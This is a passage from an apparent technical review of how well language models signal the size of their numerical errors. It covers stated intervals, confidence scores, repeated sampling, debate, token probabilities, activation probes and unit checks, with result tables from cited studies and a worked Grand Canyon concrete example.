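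How the paper groups its data might in principle weaken these effects. Its chart plots the mean relative error, so each point presumably averages several questions, but the paper doesn't explain how it forms the groups. If it groups questions by relative width, the widest group will tend to contain the model's overestimates. Other groupings might not help either, because one large overestimate raises both averages for its group. For example, if the imaginary model is exactly right on all three questions in a group, the group's mean relative width is 9.9 and its mean error is 4.05. If the model is ten times too high on one of the three, the means rise to 39.6 and 19.2.

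How much of the published trend comes from dividing interval width by the true value depends on how often the models overestimate by a large factor. When errors are small, the effect nearly disappears. For example, a model that always gives its estimate plus or minus 20% has a relative width of 0.44 when the estimate is 10% too high and 0.36 when it is 10% too low, though the error is 10% in both cases. Many news forecasts are probably that close, so some of the trend may well be real. But a few extreme values can shift a mean a lot, and the chart doesn't show how much of the trend comes from the division and how much from models giving wider intervals when their errors are larger.

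The drop in coverage from about 86% with one search to 65% with five, described earlier, is evidence that doesn't depend on dividing by the true value. If widths kept pace with errors, coverage would be about the same on easy and hard questions. Assuming errors follow a bell curve, the intervals on the five-search questions were about 1.6 times too narrow relative to those on the one-search questions. Models may have widened their intervals when they had trouble finding an answer, but they did not widen them enough. (The figures pool all eleven models, so part of the drop could also come from weaker models searching more often.)

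### Confidence that a guess is within a given distance

A confidence score relates directly to the size of an error when it gives the probability that an estimate is within a given distance of the truth. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used such scores in a test called LifeEval. In each of its 808 questions, a model is given an American's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers used the probability of dying at each age, from US life tables, to calculate the true chance that each guess would fall within the margin.

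The averages over 11 models were:

| Margin | Stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 5 and 10 years, averaged | about 64% | about 56% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The paper shows the results for 5 and 10 years only in a chart. The middle row is calculated from the paper's overall averages, assuming each margin appears in a quarter of the questions.

The models' stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but not by enough. From the narrowest margin to the widest, it rose by 46 percentage points, while the true probability rose by 82.

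These confidences imply very different beliefs about how variable lifespans are. If we treat each average as coming from a single bell curve and count "within 1 year" as three whole ages, the true probabilities imply a standard deviation of about 12 years at both the 1-year and the 20-year margin. The stated confidences imply 3.4 years at the 1-year margin and 16 years at the 20-year margin. An estimate of the typical error based on one of these scores would therefore depend mostly on which margin the question mentioned.

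People are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, but noise can't be the whole explanation here. If the models' confidences were scattered randomly around the right values, averaging over about 200 questions per margin would cancel most of the scatter, and the averages would be close to the true probabilities.

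Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with question difficulty, and the models differed greatly. A question is difficult if even the best possible guess is unlikely to fall within the margin. A slope of 0 means that the model was no more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and a slope of about 1 means that it gave roughly the same confidence on every question.

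| Model | Average stated confidence | Average true probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.78 |
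| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |

The paper classes five of these as reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the two Claude Sonnets. Their confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other six. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

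Apart from the small Llama, the models guessed almost equally well. Their average true probabilities were between 53.0% and 54.5%, and the highest possible average was 56.8%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 tied for the best guesses, but GPT-4o's slope was more than three times as steep. This suggests that guessing accurately and estimating how far off a guess might be are at least partly separate abilities.

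Some of the models may have remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had about the same slope as o3, but only one of its responses showed strong evidence. On the responses without any such evidence, the slope was 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.60 for GPT-4o, so memory doesn't explain the difference between those two.

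LifeEval is an easier test of self-knowledge than Fermi problems are. Nobody can know when a particular person will die, so the uncertainty is a fact about lifespans, which a model can learn from statistics. When a model estimates the number of cells in a human body, the answer is fixed and the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's own knowledge, which no published table lists. LifeEval's questions also state the margin, and much of a high correlation can come from simply giving more confidence when the margin is wider. The published figures don't show how well confidence followed the person's age when the margin stayed the same.

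### What a score from 0 to 100 can show

Most prompts that ask a model for its confidence don't specify how close an answer must be to count as correct. A typical one, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), asks for an integer from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". That is clear enough for a multiple-choice question, but if the question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, "correct" could mean the exact number, the right power of ten or anything in between, and a confidence of 70 could refer to any of these.

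Few published studies seem to compare such scores with the size of numerical errors. The largest suitable dataset comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose prompts ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each Fermi estimate but don't define "confidence". The paper's main text doesn't compare these confidences with the log errors. This could be done without a new experiment, using the 2.51 million answers the models gave before the debate rounds, where they saw one another's answers and confidences.

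Even a perfectly honest score would be a poor measure of large errors. Suppose "correct" means within half an order of magnitude, and a model's log errors on a question follow a bell curve centred on zero. The honest confidence then depends on the standard deviation as follows:

| Standard deviation of log error | As a factor | Honest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 68% |
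| 1 | 10 | 38% |
| 2 | 100 | 20% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10% |

Confidence falls by 27 points when the typical error grows from a factor of 1.8 to 3.2, but by only 10 points when it grows from a factor of 100 to 10,000. The log width of a well-calibrated interval doubles in both cases.

LifeEval suggests that models' actual scores are even less informative at the low end. About 91% of the confidences from its six non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from the reasoning models. With that rounding, a calibrated 20% is only two steps from a calibrated 10%. Where the true probability was below 10%, the models' average confidence was 34%. Low scores could still identify the questions with the largest errors if models gave them in the right places, but not whether an answer was off by a factor of 100 or 10,000.

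### Comparing uncertainty between models

When two models give different estimates, trusting the one with the narrower interval makes sense only if less accurate models also express less certainty. The evidence suggests that they often don't.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models on 50 factual quantities. The models gave five candidate values in a single answer, each with a weight for how likely it was. Jhang then computed the spread of the candidates on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, as in the paper's other measure on these questions, a spread of 0.05 is about 5%. Jhang separately checked how often each model knew the true value on ten development questions.

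| Model | True value known in the check | Lower quartile of spread | Median spread | Upper quartile of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.117 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.146 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.240 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.155 |
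| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.043 | 0.092 | 0.211 |

In a separate check, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, got the true value right 15% of the time, and its median spread was 9%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got it right 70% of the time, with a median spread of 14%. A user who chose between the two by picking the smaller spread would usually have picked the model that was right less often. The comparison is rough because the check used different questions from the 50 in the main test, and most of the prompts for those 50 also contained a number meant to sway the model.

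Within a model, the spread varied considerably from question to question. Its upper quartile was 15 times its lower quartile for GPT-6.1 Sol, 17 to 19 times for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about five times for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3-8B. A model that knows most of the answers and is unsure of the rest should vary its spread a lot, so we would expect the larger ratios if GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could tell which answers they knew. But confirming this would require checking whether the spreads were wider on the questions with larger errors.

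Siddiqui and Perera found a similar contrast among current models in simulated call centres. When models forecast the share of callers who would hang up under the models' own plans, the leading ones came within 0.3 percentage points of the simulated figure, while Claude Haiku 5.5 was off by 2.2 points. A model that much less accurate needs much wider intervals, but Claude Haiku 5.5's were often far too narrow on the changes that every model had to forecast, while the leading models' were not.

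## What repeated answers, token probabilities and activations reveal about error size

Researchers can estimate how uncertain a model is without asking it for an interval or a confidence score. The simplest way is to ask the same question many times. Models pick each piece of text partly at random, so their answers vary, and the amount of variation may indicate how unsure the model is. A model that puts the number of cells in a human body near 30 trillion every time looks surer than one whose answers run from 10 billion to 100 trillion. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers give a 90% interval.

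This works only if the answers scatter around the true value. If they all lie near 30 billion, the interval is narrow and misses the true value by a factor of a thousand.

### The parts of an error

To find out how often that happens, Fortuna and Bertalanič write the log error of each answer as a sum:

log error = overall bias + item-level part + residual

The overall bias is the model's average log error over all questions. The item-level part is its average log error on one question minus the overall bias, and the residual is the log error of a single answer minus the average for that question. Suppose a model overestimates by 0.3 orders of magnitude on average, but its answers to a question about cells are 3.0 orders too low on average, and one of them is 3.2 orders too low. That answer has an overall bias of +0.3, an item-level part of −3.3 and a residual of −0.2.

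The bias and the item-level part add up to the item-level error, which is the average error of all the model's answers to that question. Here it is −3.0. Asking the question again changes only the residual, so the scatter of the answers shows how large the residuals are. But the average of a thousand answers would still be about 3.0 orders of magnitude too low.

Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated the sizes of these parts from the 2.51 million answers that 15 open-weight models gave to realFP questions. After capping all errors at five orders of magnitude, they computed A, the variance of the item-level error across questions, and B, the average variance among a model's answers to the same question. The item-level share of the variance, A / (A + B), has a median of about 91% across the models and ranges from 79% to 99%. The remaining variance, about 9% at the median, comes from differences among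 a model's answers to the same question.

Wrong answer keys cause some of the error that models share on a question, because a wrong key shifts the error of every answer by the same amount. But removing the 29 questions with suspect keys reduced the typical shared error by only 5.3%.

### An interval about three times too narrow

These figures determine how wide an interval based on repeated answers would be. The item-level error has a standard deviation of 2.64 orders of magnitude, so its variance is 2.64² = 6.97. If that is 90.6% of the total variance, the total is 7.69, which leaves 0.72 for the variance among answers to the same question. Those answers therefore have a standard deviation of √0.72 = 0.85 orders of magnitude. A model's answers typically differ from their own average by a factor of about 7, while that average typically differs from the truth by a factor of more than 400.

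The interval from repeated answers would have to be 2.64 / 0.85 = 3.1 times as wide to match the errors. If the repeated answers and the errors both followed bell curves, with no overall bias and the same spread on every question, a nominal 90% interval would contain the true value 40% of the time.

Even the 0.85 figure makes the method look better than it is on a typical question, because it is a root mean square, which a few questions with wildly varying answers can dominate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič compared five answers to the same question, the middle half spanned only 0.21 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1.6) on the median question, averaged over the models. The median error is 1.86 orders of magnitude (a factor of 72), so measured in orders of magnitude it is about nine times as large as the scatter.

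Models differ a good deal in this respect. The table gives standard deviations in orders of magnitude, and their ratio is roughly how many times too narrow the interval would be.

| Model | Item-level error | Within-item spread | Ratio | Span of the middle half of five answers, median question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.25 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.45 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 0.00 |
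| Qwen3 14B | 2.57 | 0.51 | 5.0 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.64 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 0.00 |
| Marin 8B | 2.71 | 1.36 | 2.0 | 0.63 |

A zero in the last column means that at least three of the five answers were practically identical on at least half of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B gives the most consistent answers of the 15 models, but its item-level error is about average. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, is less consistent than most.

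The ratio also depends on the questions. On the 15 questions about objects in containers, the median item-level share falls to 0.763, and for gpt-oss-20b it is 0.194. Apart from a general tendency to overestimate by a factor of three, that model's errors on these questions are barely larger than the scatter of its answers, so repeated answers would give an interval of about the right width. This is a small sample of similar questions, but it shows that the threefold shortfall doesn't hold for every model and set of questions.

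### Whether answers disagree more where the error is larger

An interval that is three times too narrow could still show which answers have the largest errors. If the item-level error were exactly 3.1 times the within-item spread on every question, the item-level share would be 0.906 and the spread would rank the questions perfectly by error. The share could be the same if the spread were 0.85 on every question, but the spread would then give no information about which answers were worst. Fortuna and Bertalanič don't report how well spread and error correlate across questions, although this could be calculated from their data.

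The most direct evidence comes from chemistry. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, tested seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four properties of molecules, such as solubility in water. Chemists express all four properties as logarithms, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. In each prompt, the researchers listed between 30 and about 1,000 molecules with known values, then asked for the value of one more molecule and the standard deviation of that prediction. Every model made each prediction three times, so the researchers could compare its stated uncertainty with the spread of its three predictions.

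For three of the properties, Busch and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the test values. For those properties, the stated uncertainty tracked the errors weakly, with rank correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. The spread of the three predictions tracked the errors better in only 8 of 126 combinations of property, model and number of examples. Combining the two signals changed the correlation by a median of 0.00.

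The solubility results differed. Six of the seven models had memorized some of the published values, and the spread tracked the error better than the stated uncertainty did in 24 of 42 combinations. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the most examples, the spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the error, compared with 0.40 for the stated uncertainty. A model that remembers a value tends to repeat it. Sonnet 5.5 gave three identical predictions for 38% of the molecules whose published value at least one model could reproduce, and for 18% of the rest. Repeated answers therefore help to separate remembered values from estimates. They seem much less useful for separating good estimates from bad ones, and so for Fermi problems, which consist almost entirely of estimates.

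If a model's predictions follow a bell curve, though, the standard deviation of only three varies by about half its average size through chance alone. The standard deviation of thirty might track the errors noticeably better. The errors were also small by the standards of Fermi problems. With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5's root-mean-square error on one of the properties was 0.60, a factor of four. A signal that cannot rank errors of that size might still identify thousandfold errors.

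Studies of right-or-wrong questions have tested agreement between repeated answers on a much larger scale. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an analysis of 265,000 answers, 50 per question, in which the correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 (2025) was wrong 48% of the time when its agreement was above 80%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that some confident errors recurred in separate runs with different prompts, so they were not accidents of sampling. Part of the agreement in that study came from a preference for certain option letters, which cannot happen when the answer is a number.

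*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* also found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent from one answer to the next. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested their models with thinking modes off. In models that reason at length before answering, the scatter between repeated answers may be an even smaller fraction of the error.

### More answers, debate and temperature

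When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised and lowered disagreement in several ways, the error hardly changed, which suggests that disagreement does not reflect the size of the error.

They first combined up to thirty answers from the same model by taking the geometric mean. Thirty answers had a median of 1.7% less error than one, and at most 5.4% less. Had the answers to each question scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. With an item-level share of ρ, a team of N answers is worth

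N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which for N = 30 and ρ = 0.906 comes to 1.10. The answers did not influence one another: once the average for the question is subtracted, the correlation between the residuals is close to zero. They simply scatter around the wrong value. People have a milder version of this problem, since averaging several guesses by one person helps less than averaging guesses by several people.

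Debate had the most striking effect, bringing the answers much closer together while barely reducing their error. Five copies of a model answered a question, saw one another's answers, revised their own and then repeated the exchange. The interquartile range of the answers fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same final number on at least half of the questions. The standard deviation of the item-level error stayed at 2.64, and the error of the combined answer fell by less than 1%. A user who saw only the final answers would think the models were almost certain.

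When copies revised their answers without seeing any others, disagreement nearly doubled, from 0.221 to 0.427 orders, and the error fell about as much as it did with debate. (A software fault showed some of the debating copies a misread version of another's answer. Leaving out the affected teams did not change these findings.)

Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely text. Fortuna and Bertalanič used 0.4 in most of their tests and raised it to 1.0 for four models. The middle half of the answers then spanned 0.438 orders of magnitude, up from 0.100, while the error of the combined answer changed by about 1% at most. The root-mean-square spread grew much less, from about 0.74 to 0.90, probably because a few questions with very scattered answers dominate it at either setting. The error on individual questions stayed near 2.5 orders of magnitude, so intervals from repeated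 answers would still be about 2.8 times too narrow at the higher temperature.

Epstein and colleagues propose tuning the temperature on questions with known answers until intervals from repeated answers reach the desired coverage. They did not try it because generating so many answers costs too much. For models like the four above, a temperature of 1.0 would not be enough, and a much higher one risks widening the intervals with nonsense answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar problem in a small experiment that added random noise to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. The model's answers to the same question varied far more, but with medium-strength noise the error of the combined answer also rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude.

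### Disagreement between different models

Different models make different mistakes, so comparing their answers should expose some of the item-level error that one model's repeated answers hide. Fortuna and Bertalanič find that models' item-level errors on the same question correlate at between 0.60 and 0.69, even after removing their shared tendency to guess closer to a million. So roughly two-thirds of the variance in these errors is common to the models, and only the other third shows up as disagreement.

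This still makes a large difference to the width of an interval. In a pool of five different models, the answers to a question had a standard deviation of 2.0 orders of magnitude, and the error shared by the pool had a standard deviation of 2.3. An interval based on the pool's answers would need to be only about 1.1 times as wide. Under the same simplified assumptions as before, a nominal 90% interval from the pool would contain the true value 85% of the time, compared with 40% for one model's repeated answers.

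Part of that width may come from the weaker models. Adding a bad model to a pool nearly always widens its intervals, but the bad model's wild answers don't indicate where the others are wrong. As with repeated answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič don't report whether the pool disagreed more on questions where its error was larger. When all the models err in the same direction, as they do on very small and very large quantities, disagreement between them can't reveal the error they share.

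Combining models did little to reduce error. A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Asking a second model may therefore be more useful for judging how wrong an estimate could be than for improving it. Evidence from right-or-wrong questions is a reason for caution even in judging error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* concludes that none of the confidence signals it tested on hard benchmarks is reliable enough to use alone in deciding which answers to trust.

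### Token probabilities over powers of ten

A model's token probabilities can give a distribution of answers from a single query. Epstein and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini on FermiEval, where the answer to each question is a power of ten. They had the model reply with only the exponent, a whole number, and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They then kept the tokens that were whole numbers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

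Suppose the result is 48% for an exponent of 13, 30% for 14, 13% for 11, 6% for 12 and 3% for other values. To build a 90% interval, one adds exponents from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds 90%. Here, the exponents 13, 14 and 11 have a total probability of 91%. The interval runs from the smallest of these to the largest, from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴, so it also includes the exponent 12.

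These intervals contained the answer far more often than the ones GPT-4o-mini stated when asked. The interval scores, where lower is better, are less clear-cut:

| Nominal level | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated intervals | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
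| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

At the 90% level, the token-probability intervals miss less than half as often as the stated intervals but score worse. They must have been at least 5.4 orders of magnitude wider on average, unless the average distance by which answers fell outside them was larger, which is unlikely with so many fewer misses. The extra width probably explains much of the gain in coverage.

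At the 99% level, intervals derived from token probabilities turned many of the nearer misses into hits but left most of the enormous ones. Misses were 72% rarer than with the stated intervals, but their total distance shrank by only about a quarter. The score of 191 implies that answers fell outside the intervals by about 0.9 orders of magnitude on average, counting hits as zero, compared with about 1.2 for the stated intervals. Because only 10% of answers still fell outside, the average miss was roughly nine orders of magnitude.

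Some of those may result from the method rather than the model's beliefs. An exponent such as −12 can take more than one token because of the minus sign, and Epstein and colleagues don't explain how they handle this with a distribution over the first token. A few extreme questions could also account for much of the total distance, as with the stated intervals.

It is also unclear how much of the coverage comes from GPT-4o-mini's own probabilities. The method includes a step that flattens or sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, with T chosen to give the best interval scores on the 500 training questions. Yet the paper also lists as an advantage that the method needs no separate calibration questions. If the reported coverage includes this adjustment, it partly reflects a correction based on known answers. The test covers only one model, which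 has since been superseded, because the providers of the other two did not provide enough token probabilities.

The two kinds of interval also differ because GPT-4o-mini could reason briefly before stating an interval, but not before giving a bare exponent. Reasoning may narrow a model's distribution of answers. Epstein and colleagues define a "tunnel index" for this effect as the drop in entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) after the model writes out a line of reasoning. A positive index would not prove overconfidence. If the original distribution is the average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have written, fixing one of them can only narrow it on average, whether the reasoning is good or bad. The narrowing is a problem only when accuracy doesn't improve to match.

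Reading token probabilities after the reasoning is probably worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examined small models on science questions and found that, by the time they reached the answer, nearly all the probability was on one candidate. This was just as true of answers that disagreed with the majority. The model is mostly repeating the result of the calculation it has just written, so the final token's probabilities no longer show any doubt about the guessed factors.

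### Predicting a model's answers from its activations

Piskorz and colleagues asked whether a model's activations, before it writes the first digit, already contain the distribution of answers that repeated sampling would produce. They used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that writes each digit as a separate token, so the size of a large number isn't settled until the model has written several tokens. The model had to continue a series of numbers. Most of the data were artificial curves with added noise, about 66,000 series in all, with values within ±1, ±10, ±1,000 or ±10,000.

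For each series, the researchers drew 100 answers from the model and recorded its activations at the last token of the input, in the last eight layers. They then trained a small network, called a probe, on those activations. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude of the answer the model will give, and another predicts the value relative to that order of magnitude. Splitting the task keeps the largest numbers from dominating the training. The probe predicted the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time.

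A second version of the probe predicts seven quantiles of the model's answers, from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point. Its training penalizes low and high predictions unequally. For the 95% quantile, the penalty per unit of distance is 19 times as large when the prediction is below a sampled answer as when it is above, so the total penalty is lowest at the value that 95% of the answers fall below. The resulting 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's answers on the artificial series.

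On real data, such as daily births and airline passenger numbers, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the answers when the probe had trained on other series from the same collections. The share fell to 82.1% for collections that were not in the training data, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. A probe may therefore need retraining for each new kind of question, and nobody has published one for Fermi problems.

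All of these percentages refer to the model's own answers. They show that the probe can predict how widely Llama 2's answers would scatter, but a 90% interval of this kind can contain 90% of the answers and still miss the truth every time. On the artificial series with values between −1 and 1, the probe's estimate of the model's average answer was off by about 0.08 (root mean square), while the average answer was off from the true next value by about 0.24. A flawless probe of the average answer would still be off from the true value by about 0.24, though some of that error is noise in the series that no forecaster could predict. Such a probe can replace repeated sampling with less computation, since its forecasts of the next value were as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers. On Fermi problems, its intervals would presumably be several times too narrow, which is also the main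 weakness of sampling.

How models represent numbers internally doesn't seem to explain the largest errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite AlquBoj and colleagues (2025) and Cacioli (2026) for the finding that language models encode numbers on a compressed scale, and they suggest that the pull of estimates toward a million may be a behavioural counterpart. If the scale is roughly logarithmic, the same imprecision produces the same percentage error for large and small numbers, so it would not make a model nearly right about Everest and wrong by a factor of a thousand about cells. The pull toward a million, as shown earlier, also accounts for little of the variation in error between questions.

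### Probes trained on known answers

One could train a probe to predict the error itself by replacing the model's sampled answers with the true values. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) reports a similar probe for trivia questions, where answers are either right or wrong. Four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions and then assessed their own answers, and the probe was trained on their activations to predict which answers were correct. It scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 87% to 90% of the time, compared with 79% to 84% for a method based on how much repeated answers differed in meaning. For these models, the activations contained information about correctness that the differences among answers did not show.

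The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to expect this. A model computes its token probabilities from its activations, and its answers are random draws from those probabilities. Each step can lose information about the truth, but neither can add any. In one of the survey's illustrations, a very small model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, while its activations resemble those it has when it is uncertain.

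It is unknown whether this extends to the size of a numerical error. According to the survey, most research tests uncertainty only against correctness. Training a probe on log errors instead would require many questions with reliable answers. The probe might also learn which topics or units tend to go with large errors in the training set. That would be useful to a user but would not show that the model itself represents how wrong it is.

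## Whether unit and plausibility checks catch order-of-magnitude mistakes

Some wrong numbers, such as a salary of ten trillion dollars, are easy to spot without any measure of the model's uncertainty. People catch these mistakes by checking the units or comparing the result with something they know, and which check works depends on the mistake. Developers build the same checks into prompts and software.

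### Five causes and five checks

The simplest cause of an order-of-magnitude mistake is a lost power of ten. Multiplying 3 × 10⁵ by 4 × 10⁶ gives 1.2 × 10¹², but forgetting to carry the one gives 1.2 × 10¹¹. A wrong prefix or conversion can cause a much larger error. If a question asks for a company's funding in millions of dollars and the right answer is 3.5, a model that answers 3,500,000 is off by a factor of a million.

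A model can also give a value on the wrong scale. Renda and colleagues let models give their estimates as a lognormal distribution, whose first parameter is the natural logarithm of the median. For a median of 30 dollars, that parameter should be about 3.4. A model that enters 30 instead puts the median at e³⁰, or about ten trillion dollars.

The other two causes are a wrong factor, such as a wrong figure for how many cigarettes a smoker has a day, and a wrong formula. Both can occur even when the arithmetic and units are correct.

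A dimension check confirms that the result is the right kind of quantity, such as a volume rather than an area. Unit tracking means carrying every unit and prefix through the calculation. A bound is a value that the answer cannot exceed or fall below. One can also estimate the quantity again from different factors, or compare the result with a known reference value.

| Cause | Dimension check | Unit tracking | Bound | Second route | Reference value |
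|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost power of ten | no | no | if tight enough | yes | yes |
| Wrong prefix or conversion | no | yes | usually | yes | yes |
| Value on the wrong scale | no | only if the scale has a label | usually | yes | yes |
| Wrong factor | no | no | sometimes | if it avoids that factor | if it covers that factor |
| Wrong formula | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | if it uses another formula | yes |

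The dimension check does worst. It cannot expose a wrong prefix, because millimetres and kilometres are both lengths, so a millionfold error passes.

A bound on the answer can expose a mistake that a unit check misses. *The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, gives an example from a set of everyday calculation questions. Seven LEDs in parallel and a resistor draw a total of 5 milliamps from a 12-volt supply, and the model must calculate the power the resistor dissipates. The correct answer is 42 milliwatts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 294 because it gave each LED its own 5 milliamps. Its answer has the right units, but the whole circuit draws only 12 × 5 = 60 milliwatts, so the resistor cannot dissipate 294.

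How well a second estimation route catches mistakes depends on the accuracy of both estimates. Suppose the base-10 log error of each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a factor of about three, and the two errors are independent. Flagging estimates that differ by more than a factor of 100 would catch 92% of thousandfold slips in one of them, with false alarms on only 0.5% of questions, but it would catch just 8% of tenfold slips. Lowering the threshold to a factor of ten would catch half of the tenfold slips but raise false alarms to 16%. If both routes rest on the same wrong assumption, the estimates will agree and the check will miss the error at any threshold.

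### The Grand Canyon estimate

The Grand Canyon question, which appeared earlier as a scoring example, shows how a mistake can survive several of these checks. Sentinel asked a model what fraction of the canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. The model divided a mass of concrete by its density to get a volume, then divided that by the volume of the canyon. The tonnes cancel, the cubic metres cancel, and the result is a pure fraction, as it should be. The midpoints of the model's ranges compare with Sentinel's reference calculation as follows (the reference masses assume the model's own density for concrete, 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre):

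| Quantity | Model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete per year, by mass | 4.2 billion tonnes | 28 billion tonnes |
| Concrete per year, by volume | 1.7 km³ | 11.8 km³ |
| Volume of the canyon | 3,760 km³ | 4,170 km³ |
| Share of the canyon filled | 0.046% | 0.28% |
| Concrete per person per year | 0.5 tonnes | 3.5 tonnes |

The estimate of the canyon's volume is only about 10% too low, so almost all of the error comes from the concrete. The model recalled estimates of 4–5 billion tonnes of concrete a year, which is roughly the world's output of cement. Sentinel's calculation starts from 4.0–4.2 billion tonnes of cement and assumes that each cubic metre of concrete contains 300–400 kilograms of it.

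Tracking units would not have helped, because a tonne of cement and a tonne of concrete have the same unit. Labelling each figure with its substance would help only if the model had correctly identified the substance.

The model checked its recalled total by estimating that China might make 2–3 billion tonnes and the rest of the world another 2–3 billion. The sum agreed with the recalled total, probably because the regional guesses came from the same confused memory. For the canyon, the model also had two estimates, one from the canyon's dimensions and one from a remembered volume of about 4,000 cubic kilometres, and both were right. Nothing in the model's working shows that the matching figures were right for the canyon but wrong for the tonnage.

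The model's output included the world population, about eight billion, but never used it. Dividing the model's estimate by that figure gives half a tonne of concrete per person per year, or 1.4 kilograms a day. That looks reasonable, perhaps more so than the reference value of 3.5 tonnes. The division makes the estimate easier to judge, but it exposes the error only to someone who already has some idea of how much concrete is used per person.

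One can try to estimate yearly concrete use per person from scratch. Suppose each person's share of all buildings, roads and other structures contains 75 cubic metres of concrete and lasts 50 years. Replacing it takes 1.5 cubic metres a year, about seven times the model's figure of 0.22, which should raise suspicion. But a share of 25 cubic metres is about as believable, and replacing that takes 0.5 cubic metres a year, which is close enough to the model's figure for it to pass the check.

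A bound based on cement would work better. Concrete is mostly sand, gravel and water, so the world's concrete must weigh several times as much as the cement in it. If a model recalled 4 billion tonnes for both, comparing them would show that one of the figures was wrong. This model never mentioned cement, and coming up with that check would have required much the same knowledge as avoiding the mistake.

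The model's stated uncertainty did not help either. In its reasoning, the model widened the range for concrete to 2–8 billion tonnes to be "more generous with uncertainty", but then used 2.5–7 billion in its code. The reference value of 28 billion is far outside both ranges, so the final answer was 4.5 of the model's own standard deviations too low.

### How often units are to blame

Unit mistakes are almost absent from some benchmarks and dominate the errors in others. In October 2025, Herambourg and colleagues put their 500 questions to five widely used models, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded. The models got between 45% and 63% right. The wrong answers broke down as follows:

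| Type of error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% |
| Calculation | 33.4% |
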